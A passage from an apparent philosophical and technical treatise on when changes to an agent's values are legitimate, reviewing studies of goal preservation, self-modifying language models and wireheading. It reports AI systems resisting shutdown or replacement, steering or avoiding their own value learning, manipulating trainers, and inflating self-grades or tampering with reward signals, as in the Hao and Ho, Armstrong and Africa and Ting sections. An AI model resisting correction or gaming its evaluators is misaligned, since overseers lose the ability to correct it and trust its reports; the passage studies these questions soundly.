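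Demski proposes that the system decide which of its future beliefs to endorse by estimating how legitimate they will be. When it considers a plan to manipulate its trainers, it should disregard whatever it would come to believe as a result. It would then have nothing to gain from corrupting the feedback. Demski thinks it also wouldn't resist being shut down or modified, unless there were real signs of something illegitimate. The humans have obligations too, since deliberately training the system to believe falsehoods would also be illegitimate.

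This is the kind of restriction that Jeffrey placed on the reflection principle, and it has the same drawback, because the system now needs a way to recognise legitimate beliefs. It could make the dangerous error of mistaking an honest correction for tampering. It would then have a reason to ignore the correction, much as a cult recruit may have learned to regard all outside criticism as corrupt. Under full trust, the system would accept even corrections it would otherwise reject.

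Demski doesn't offer a definition that would prevent this mistake. He thinks legitimacy may be as complex as human values, and hopes that a system that starts out roughly right about it would improve with human help. But he lists several dozen features that make reasoning more trustworthy, many of which require more than the reasoner's own approval. For example, the same method should have worked in other cases that people can check, separate lines of argument should reach the same conclusion, and the conclusion should have survived serious attempts to refute it.

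### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

There is some evidence about how far current systems can judge changes to themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to write their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it, rejected it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model had not stopped sooner.

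Each model did three runs under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in all. One instruction set no goal, one was for the model to make itself happier, and one was for it to make itself better in whatever way it chose. Models stopped on their own in 15 of the 18 runs with no goal, 9 of the 18 happiness runs, and 7 of the 18 improvement runs. The differences between models were larger than the differences between instructions.

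Stroganov also tested whether the changes in the improvement runs made any difference to the answers. For each change in a sample, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if both choices matched. He left out Gemini because the base model was no longer available.

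| Model | Drafts rejected | Runs in which it stopped | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 43.8% | 2 of 9 | – | – | – |
| Grok-4 | 18.1% | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

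GPT-5.1 had approved all of these changes when it adopted them, but when it compared the answers blind, it preferred those from the old prompt more than twice as often as those from the new one. The new prompts were long and elaborate, and it mostly preferred the shorter, more focused answers it gave without them. Its approval evidently depended on knowing which version was new, or on a test too weak to reveal the difference.

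GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts. Stroganov let one run continue to 101 versions, and GPT-4o still hadn't stopped. When it adopted the fiftieth version, it described a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced headings and adjectives, such as "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Stroganov concludes that the changes made no difference to GPT-4o's answers. That may be right, but the blind comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer both times in about half the cases. GPT-4o reversed its choice in all 20, so it was probably choosing by position and would have missed a real improvement too.

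The two Claude models rejected most of their drafts and always stopped, usually within three versions. The evidence that they knew when to stop is weak. Most of their wins in the blind comparison came from the first prompt they wrote, which replaced an empty one. They made only six later changes in the improvement runs, and the results split evenly between better, worse and no consistent preference. Across all five models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Rejecting drafts is also only loosely associated with stopping, since Gemini rejected far more than Grok-4 and stopped less often. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped to write the paper.

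With three runs for each combination of model and instruction, a single different outcome would change a stopping rate by a third. The companies that provide the models may also add hidden instructions, and some runs ended only because they reached a technical limit. The model under study was always the judge in the blind comparison, so the results show whether it could detect an improvement by its own standards, not whether there was one. The models changed only their instructions, not the trained networks that did the drafting and judging. An agent that could alter its own judgement would have even less to check its changes against.

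The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version on. Still, in 22 of the 54 runs, words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared from one version to the next. Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved, so the results are evidence of persistent vocabulary and only indirectly of persistent values.

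Stroganov also searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations from the improvement runs for signs that they had considered chance. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer under a new prompt is weak evidence that the prompt is better. No note mentioned that an apparent improvement might be luck, and no model repeated a test to check. Each could have asked the same question several times under the old prompt to see how much its answers already varied.

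## Judging a change of values by the values held now

The language models in Stroganov's study kept or rejected each new prompt by the standards they already had. People often judge a possible change in their values in the same way, by asking whether it would serve what they care about now. On this criterion, a change of values is legitimate if the agent's present values favour it. Write u for the agent's present utility function and E for an expectation based on her present credences. The change passes if

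$$E(u \mid \text{change}) > E(u \mid \text{no change})$$

The same function u appears on both sides. When the selves before and after a change disagree about it, as the two Bobs did about the conspiracy material, the earlier self's judgment determines whether the change meets the criterion.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. *Preference stability* explains that Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he expects that he would then murder people, which he regards as bad.

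Suppose, using invented numbers, that Gandhi values each murder at −1. The pill has a 0.9 chance of working, and if it works he will kill ten people. The expected utility of taking it is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9, and that of refusing it is 0. If the pill would make him value each murder at +1, taking it would be worth +9 by his new values. He can predict that he would be glad to have taken it, but this gives him no reason to take it now.

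The reasoning is general. Suppose a change of values affects the world only through what the agent later chooses to do. An agent who goes on aiming at u will choose whatever she expects to be best by u. If she aims at some other function v instead, her choices might happen to be equally good by u, but they can't be expected to be better:

$$E(u \mid \text{she later aims at } v) \le E(u \mid \text{she later aims at } u)$$

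An agent that judges a change of values only by its effects has no reason to refuse a change that has none. If Gandhi were about to spend the rest of his life alone in a cell, he would have nobody to kill, so this reasoning would give him no reason to refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Most people would still refuse it, presumably because they also care about what kind of person they are.

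Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applied this argument to artificial agents and concluded that almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value playing checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

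Omohundro predicts what agents will do, whereas the criterion is a claim about which changes are acceptable. The robot's resistance does not show that its owner would be wrong to change it.

### Three ways for an agent to value its future

The prediction depends on how an agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future and measures how well an agent using each one does by its original utility function.

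A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it takes into account how a modified version of itself would choose. Write u_t for the utility function the agent has at time t, and γ for a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The three agents maximise

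$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E_{\text{same}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\Big] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & E_{\text{same}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\Big] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & E_{\text{actual}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

where "same" marks a forecast in which the agent keeps choosing as it does now, and "actual" a forecast that allows for its modifications.

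Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility function to 1 regardless of what happens on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a constant reward of s per step is worth s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s. Suppose also that the agent receives a chess reward of 0.5 per step while it cares about chess and would receive 0.1 if it stopped caring.

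| Agent | Value of leaving its utility function alone | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to make every outcome score the maximum. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so it might ruin itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only modifications that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. If a modified version would act worse in any situation that could arise, the agent would foresee this and prefer not to create it. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself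 only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent is safe even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

The realistic agent follows the present-values criterion, while the hedonistic agent judges a change by the values it would have afterwards. Aneri reasons hedonistically if she chooses the police because the work would suit the person it would turn her into. This is a poor way to judge a change, because the same reasoning would favour any change that left her easier to please.

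The proof of the realistic agent's caution assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. The proof also covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent keeps its original utility function even when that function is a mistake. It will resist designers who try to correct the function. If they built it to learn its values over time, it may want to modify itself to stop learning.

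### When present values favour a change

The argument for refusing assumed that an agent's new values affect outcomes only through its own later choices. But others may also react to what the agent values. Omohundro's exceptions are mostly of this kind. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. A military system that has lost a war would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" for a similar reason. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but its owner will scrap it unless it accepts an interest in checkers, which would leave it time for only 500 games of chess. By its present values, 500 games are better than none, so it accepts.

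The criterion therefore counts changes that people accept under threat as legitimate. If a gunman will kill a hundred strangers unless Gandhi takes the pill, and Gandhi only wants as few murders as possible, his present values favour taking it. A LessWrong contributor, erratio, asks whether he should take it if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. That depends on whether he wants fewer murders or wants not to be a murderer himself. But if Gandhi takes the pill because of the gunman's threat, the gunman has forced the change on him, and it seems wrong to call it legitimate just because the alternative was worse. A defender of the criterion could compare the change with what would have happened without the threat, but then she is judging how the change came about as well as what Gandhi values.

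A person may also need a different character to make a commitment believable. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example that he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. If the man gives in, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and invites him to kill them. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber may as well leave before the police arrive. The man's love for his children gave him reason to stop responding to threats against them. The agent that would rewrite itself to pay Omega has a similar reason, because it too gains from how others predict it will behave.

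Second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or to act on, provide another exception. For example, Giang wishes to be more like his friend Gail. Suppose he expects that spending time with her will make him less stern, which is worth 5 to him in itself, but that he will achieve 2 units less of serious work. Judged by his present values, the change is a net gain of 3. Everitt and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to Giang, because they assume that utility depends on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on what it does to its own values.

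Second-order desires also make the criterion harder to apply. If a man craves gambling but wishes he didn't, whether his present values favour a treatment that would remove the craving depends on how much weight each desire has. The criterion doesn't supply these weights, so they have to come from some other account of what he really values.

### A series of small steps

Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer in one step, but he might accept the same change in small steps. In the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save many lives, so by his present values he has good reason to take the pill. Alexander's version inspired the short story *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, by Mir-Montazeri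 and Kirchner.

Suppose Gandhi is willing to lose 5 points of reluctance but no more, so he plans to take five pills and stop at 95. After five pills, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance and is willing to go down to 90. If he is willing to lose another 5 points each time he reaches his limit, he will take a hundred pills and end up with no reluctance at all. Each pill was acceptable by the values he held when he took it, but at the start he would have refused the whole series for any amount of money.

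A realistic agent would predict, before taking the first pill, that it leads to the hundredth, and he would refuse it. Refusing protects him, but he gives up the million dollars he would have received for a change that would have been harmless by itself. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance to stopping at a particular point, with a penalty for his later selves if they continue.

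People rarely know where a series of small changes will take them, so they usually can't follow this advice. A journalist who agrees to slant one story doesn't know that she is taking the first of many steps. The criterion also doesn't specify whether to judge her later career by the values she had when she started or by those she had at each step. If we use her starting values, it is unclear why the series should begin with her first job. Her values then resulted from many earlier changes, which her ten-year-old self might not have approved of.

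### Agents that are still learning their values

Someone who isn't sure what to value has a reason to find out, and her present values could favour a change that results from what she learns. AI designers have hoped to use this by building agents that start out uncertain and learn their values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that such an agent may refuse to learn, or may steer what it is taught. It could question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or bribe someone to give the answer it wants.

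In Armstrong's main example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it ought to bake cakes and 0.5 that it ought to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 otherwise. Before it acts, it can ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because they have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake has an expected value of only 0.5.

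Suppose it judges the option of asking by its present, undecided values. With probability 0.5 the programmers will say "cake", and it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. With probability 0.5 they will say "death", and it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking, so it prefers not to ask. Applied this literally, the present-values criterion prevents an agent that knows it is uncertain from resolving its uncertainty.

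The agent does better if it judges the action it would take after each answer by the values that would be correct given that answer. One cake is worth 1 if cakes are right, and three deaths are worth 3 if deaths are right. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

But the agent might still avoid the question if it can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and get 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly divided and it expects 1.5 from causing three deaths, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would make an effort to have someone confirm that cakes are right.

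Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Write C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a, the agent's credence in C(u) must equal the credence it expects to have after the action:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$$

This applies the reflection principle's requirement about averages to values. If the agent is certain that its programmers will say "cake", it must already be certain that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by not asking.

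The condition doesn't remove every opportunity to cheat. Suppose the agent knows that it can produce three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects 1.5 from producing whichever is easier. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right thing is the harder one. If it listens, it will produce one unit of the right thing and get 1, so it would rather not hear. Yet its expected credence in cakes is 0.5 whether it listens or not, so the condition is satisfied. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to hold on the supposition of any fact h:

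$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big) = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

The agent knows that if deaths are the easier option, it would hear that they are wrong. The stronger condition requires the agent to already think that deaths are wrong if they are the easier option, so it can no longer gain by refusing to listen.

Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful. He also offers a cruder design that makes an agent indifferent to having its values replaced. When the agent switches from u to v, the designers adjust its score so that, leaving out a constant, it becomes

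$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

Say an agent expects to score 8 by its old values if it doesn't switch, and 3 by its new values if it does. If it switches, it receives v − 3 + 8, where v is its score by the new values. It expects 8 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the switch or bring it about. The drawbacks are that the agent would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values, and that it has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates it.

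Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent only to the changes its program accepts, and to resist illegitimate ones. The designers must therefore decide beforehand which changes are legitimate, and indifference doesn't help them decide.

### What language models choose

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied which changes to themselves language models reject. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues stating what "I" refers to when the model uses it. In different versions, "I" referred to the model's trained parameters, the process now running, its whole model family, its objective, or its preferences. The dialogues also covered what would count as the end of this self, but the researchers removed anything that expressed a preference or intention.

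They then told each model that an operator proposed to replace or end one of these things, that both arrangements met the team's requirements, and that the decision was up to the model. The table gives the percentage of decisions that rejected the proposal, averaged over the five models in Hao and Ho's detailed results.

| Proposal | Untrained models | Version trained to identify with the thing at stake | Other four trained versions |
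|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the parameters | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| End the running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Retire the model family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Replace the objective | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Replace the preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

Hao and Ho write that every trained version rejected the loss of its own "I" more often than the untrained models did, by 8 percentage points for the objective and 24 for preferences. Their detailed results don't support either comparison. The untrained models already rejected new preferences almost every time, and the differences of 8 and 24 points match the gap between each version and the other trained versions. Some of the untrained models' figures are also unreliable because one model, gpt-oss, usually declined to answer. Only nine of its 64 responses about replacing the objective contained a decision.

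The other self-descriptions had a larger effect on models' answers about their preferences. Versions trained to identify with their model family rejected new preferences only 41 per cent of the time. Omohundro's argument doesn't predict this, because an agent has the same reason to protect its goals whatever it takes "I" to mean. The untrained models' answers fit his prediction better, but those models might also have answered as they did because they had learned to be cautious about unexplained changes.

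Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models had the successor take instructions from the operator in 96 per cent of their decisions, and trained it to see itself as their continuation in 4 per cent. Models trained to identify with their objective chose continuation in 44 per cent of decisions, and those trained to identify with their preferences did so in 43 per cent. One would expect this result if the training had made goals matter more to the models, because an agent that wants its goals to survive has a reason to build successors that share them.

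But the models were answering hypothetical questions, with no tools and no way to affect what happened to them. The differences between versions on the same question are good evidence that the training changed their answers, and developers can use such answers to decide which behaviour to test for. The answers don't show that a model would resist a real update, that a model which approves of one would cooperate with it, or that the model has values the change would frustrate. It may have learned to describe a character and then answered as that character would. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

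In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) let agents edit a statement of their values. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions and read a short value statement at the start of each. One statement, "openness", favoured bold changes, while another, "conservation", favoured proven methods. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, the researchers compared runs with fixed statements to runs in which the agents could revise them and carry the revisions forward.

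When the statements were fixed, openness had the highest average score of the six conditions, about 572,000, and conservation had the lowest, about 512,000. When agents could revise the statements, openness fell to about 557,000 and conservation rose to about 537,000, so the gap shrank to about a third of its original size. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had grown to several times their original length, and most had become specific to the task.

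These agents did not preserve the values they started with, but they are probably not a counterexample to Omohundro. The statements they changed were advice about how to work, and each agent also had a scorer that measured how well its program did. An agent that mainly wants a higher score has a reason to rewrite advice that doesn't help, much as the man who likes chocolate loses interest in an empty box. The experiment covered one problem, with ten runs in each condition, and it measured the quality of the programs rather than whether the agents' earlier values favoured each revision.

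### What the criterion forbids and permits

The criterion handles the simplest cases well. It explains why Gandhi should refuse the pill and why what the cult did to Elsa was wrong, since she didn't care for jazz and didn't want to be coerced into loving it.

The criterion does worse with moral growth. Suppose a friend offers a slave owner the testimony of people who escaped slavery. The owner suspects that reading it would move him to free his slaves, which would be a disaster by his current values, since he cares about his wealth and his standing among his neighbours. So he refuses to read it. If he comes across the testimony anyway and it changes him, the criterion counts the change as illegitimate, even though it is a clear example of moral learning.

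A defender of the criterion can reply that the slave owner also wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He would then resemble the version of Armstrong's agent that judges each answer by the values that would be correct, and his present values might favour reading the testimony. Many people do want to do what is right in this sense, which makes the criterion much less conservative than the Gandhi example suggests. But the reply doesn't help with the people who most need to change, those who are certain that slavery is right.

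The criterion is also too permissive. Suppose a religious believer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that ordinary life will weaken his devotion. He could reduce the chance to 0.01 by joining a community that keeps outsiders away and drills its members in doctrine every day. If he values his devotion above everything else, his present values favour indoctrinating himself. They would also favour a drug that left him unable to doubt. Similarly, Gandhi's values might favour a pill that made him unable to reconsider his pacifism. Many people would find Gandhi's pill less troubling than the believer's community, probably because they approve of pacifism, but legitimacy isn't supposed to depend on which value someone ends up with.

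One way to improve the criterion is to ask whether the agent, judging by its present values, approves of the method of change rather than the expected result. The slave owner may accept that honest testimony is a good way to form a view, even though he dislikes the view it would lead him to. Gandhi can reject the murder pill because he doesn't want pills to decide what he values. This version allows more growth, but it still doesn't rule out the believer's community, because he approves of its methods too.

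## Wireheading

An agent needs a signal of how well it is doing by its own values, such as a score, a sensor reading or a feeling of satisfaction. If it can raise the signal directly, it can stop doing what the signal was supposed to measure, even if its values never change. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which psychologists ran wires into rats' brains.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

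Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, describes how one of these psychologists found the effect by accident. At McGill University, Olds was testing whether rats would seek or avoid electrical stimulation of a region of the midbrain that controls sleep. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. Olds gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept returning there. When he instead shocked it for each step towards another corner, it got there within five minutes. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms. The rat received the shock halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

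Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that did nothing except send a pulse of current to their brains. The first rat to try it learned within about five minutes and then pressed roughly once every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

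Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, tested whether the rats pressed the pedal out of a compulsion caused by being in a small box. Hungry rats had to run a maze to reach the pedal. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days, so they had learned where the stimulation was and went looking for it. Rats also crossed a floor that painfully shocked their feet to reach the stimulation, and they endured more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating would endure for food.

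Later accounts often make the story more extreme. Yampolskiy writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the stimulation displaced all interest in food, water, sex and sleep and led to an early death. Olds's report is more mixed. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept before starting again. Rats with the electrode in the forebrain seemed to get their fill. One that pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed it only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

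Olds thought the current excited the same cells that normally make food and sex rewarding. If so, pressing the lever affected a rat's reward system the way a meal would, even though the rat ate nothing.

### What counts as wireheading

Wireheading is getting a high evaluation by tampering with the evaluator, without achieving what it was meant to measure. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules, did this in two ways. It kept a record of which rules had contributed to good results, and one rule did nothing but add its own name to that record. On some nights, Eurisko also changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Lenat solved the problem by moving the evaluation code to where Eurisko could not change it.

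An agent can also corrupt the information its evaluator receives without changing the evaluator itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. Some writers reserve "wireheading" for changes to the evaluator itself, but the car also gets a high evaluation by tampering, without taking its passenger to the destination.

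An agent that makes an ordinary mistake may also wrongly think it is doing well, but it hasn't arranged the mistake. In an example from *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head trying to dry his hair.

Exploiting a badly specified task is also different from wireheading. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe a robot that earns rewards for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers want it to explore, but it learns to turn in circles. Its sensors and scoring work correctly, so the designers need to write a better task. That would not have helped if the robot had tampered with its sensors.

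Wireheading can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a loophole. One robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give this as an example of exploiting a loophole. Everitt and Hutter's group would ask whether the agent had changed how its sensor readings relate to the facts by more than its designers allowed for. For example, a robot may turn its head but not tape a picture over its lens. By that test, the gripper's behavior looks more like wireheading.

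Someone who cooks a good dinner for the pleasure of eating it isn't wireheading, because she gets the pleasure from the dinner. Yampolskiy uses the word more broadly. He includes contraception, novels and films because they trigger rewards that evolution attached to something else. But a couple who use contraception don't want a child, so they haven't missed anything they were trying to achieve. Changing one's grades in the school computer, another of his examples, fits the narrower definition well.

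### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. Write o for what the world sends and d for the program running in the box. The agent then observes

$$d(o)$$

At first d leaves everything as it is, but the agent can rewrite it at any time and so show itself whatever it likes.

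A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible, will use the box because the reward is one of its observations. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's credence that it has a delusion box, and r the average reward it could earn without using one. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least p × 1 per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even on the generous assumption that it would earn full reward in a world without a box. It therefore prefers the box at the latest when

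$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that could earn 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a description of its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can produce the right observations in two steps and achieving the goal in the real world takes five, the agent will prefer the box as long as it is more than one-eighth confident that the box exists. Their prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will program the box to show something predictable, since it would make mistakes predicting the real world.

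Only their knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid living in the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. Because it wrote the program in the box, it can't learn anything about the world outside from the program's output.

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to replace its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, but the other two agents that use the box have to blind themselves to the world. If the environment could also alter the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent might need to see the world, because with its reward fixed at the maximum, it could lose reward only by being altered. Ring and Orseau argue that under some conditions it would behave like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

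They present these results mostly as informal arguments about ideal agents that no computer could run. They also conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. This doesn't follow, because an agent that can't fake the knowledge it wants might still do harm to get it, for example by flooding a valley to see what happens.

The three agents that use the box have utility functions defined over their observations. Such an agent could judge every change to itself by its present values, as the chess agent did when it refused to set its utility function to 1. It could still use the box, because its present values would favour doing so.

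### Tampering by trained systems

Africa and Ting tested whether language models learn to inflate their own grades when the grades determine their reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward was the model's own grade. Each run lasted 500 rounds. Since Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, any difference between them must come from rewarding the grade.

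On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so more than half of it occurred without any incentive. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

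The experiment shows that rewarding models for the grades they give themselves raises those grades. It is weaker evidence that wireheading draws models away from their task, because Selfgrade did not reward good summaries. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The summary scores measured overlap with a reference text, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1 on such a measure, so some of the inflation in both conditions may come from the scale. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly.

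A later experiment suggests that an opportunity to tamper can do damage even when tampering pays badly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simple agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, they had three artificial needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew with time, and relieving them earned a reward. The strength of the agent's drive D was the sum of the squares of its needs. Each need started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75. Each step paid the amount by which D fell, so over a whole attempt the intermediate values cancel:

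$$\text{total relief} = D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}} \le 0.75$$

Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Metoyer calculates that an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then went to the goal would have scored at least 1.46, about twice what the trained agents got. The trained agents behaved almost at random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. One possible explanation is that the needs had been guiding agents towards the key and the door, and no longer did so once agents could easily reset them. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the task in all 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.01, they learned it in only 3.

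Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because it helps them maximise their objective. Metoyer's agents scored poorly even on their own reward, so a system can become satisfied and useless without any clever plan to do so.

### Why tampering seems illegitimate

An argument that wireheading is an illegitimate change can be set out as follows.

1. The agent's values concern the world.
2. The signal matters to the agent only as evidence about the world.
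3. Tampering severs the signal from the world.

So after tampering, a high signal is no evidence that the agent's values are being met. The agent's later satisfaction can't justify the tampering because, like the recruit's belief in his cult, it would have been just as strong however things had turned out.

Whether an agent's values concern the world depends on the agent. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of valuing an action a. Write s for a state of the world, r for the reward the agent observes, u for a utility function and B for the agent's credences:

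$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

The reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so an agent that uses it gains nothing by faking a reward. A chess program built on the first formula has no values about the board. If it makes its sensor report a win, it hasn't acted against its own values, although it isn't doing what its designers wanted. Most people have at least some values of the second kind. A mother who wants her son to get home safely would refuse a pill that convinced her he had.

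The signal may also matter for its own sake. Pain is evidence of injury, but it is bad even when it provides no new information. A patient who takes a painkiller after an operation stops her pain from reflecting the state of her body. This is legitimate, because she wanted relief from the pain as well as a healthy body. The argument applies to her only if she uses the painkiller to convince herself that the wound has healed.

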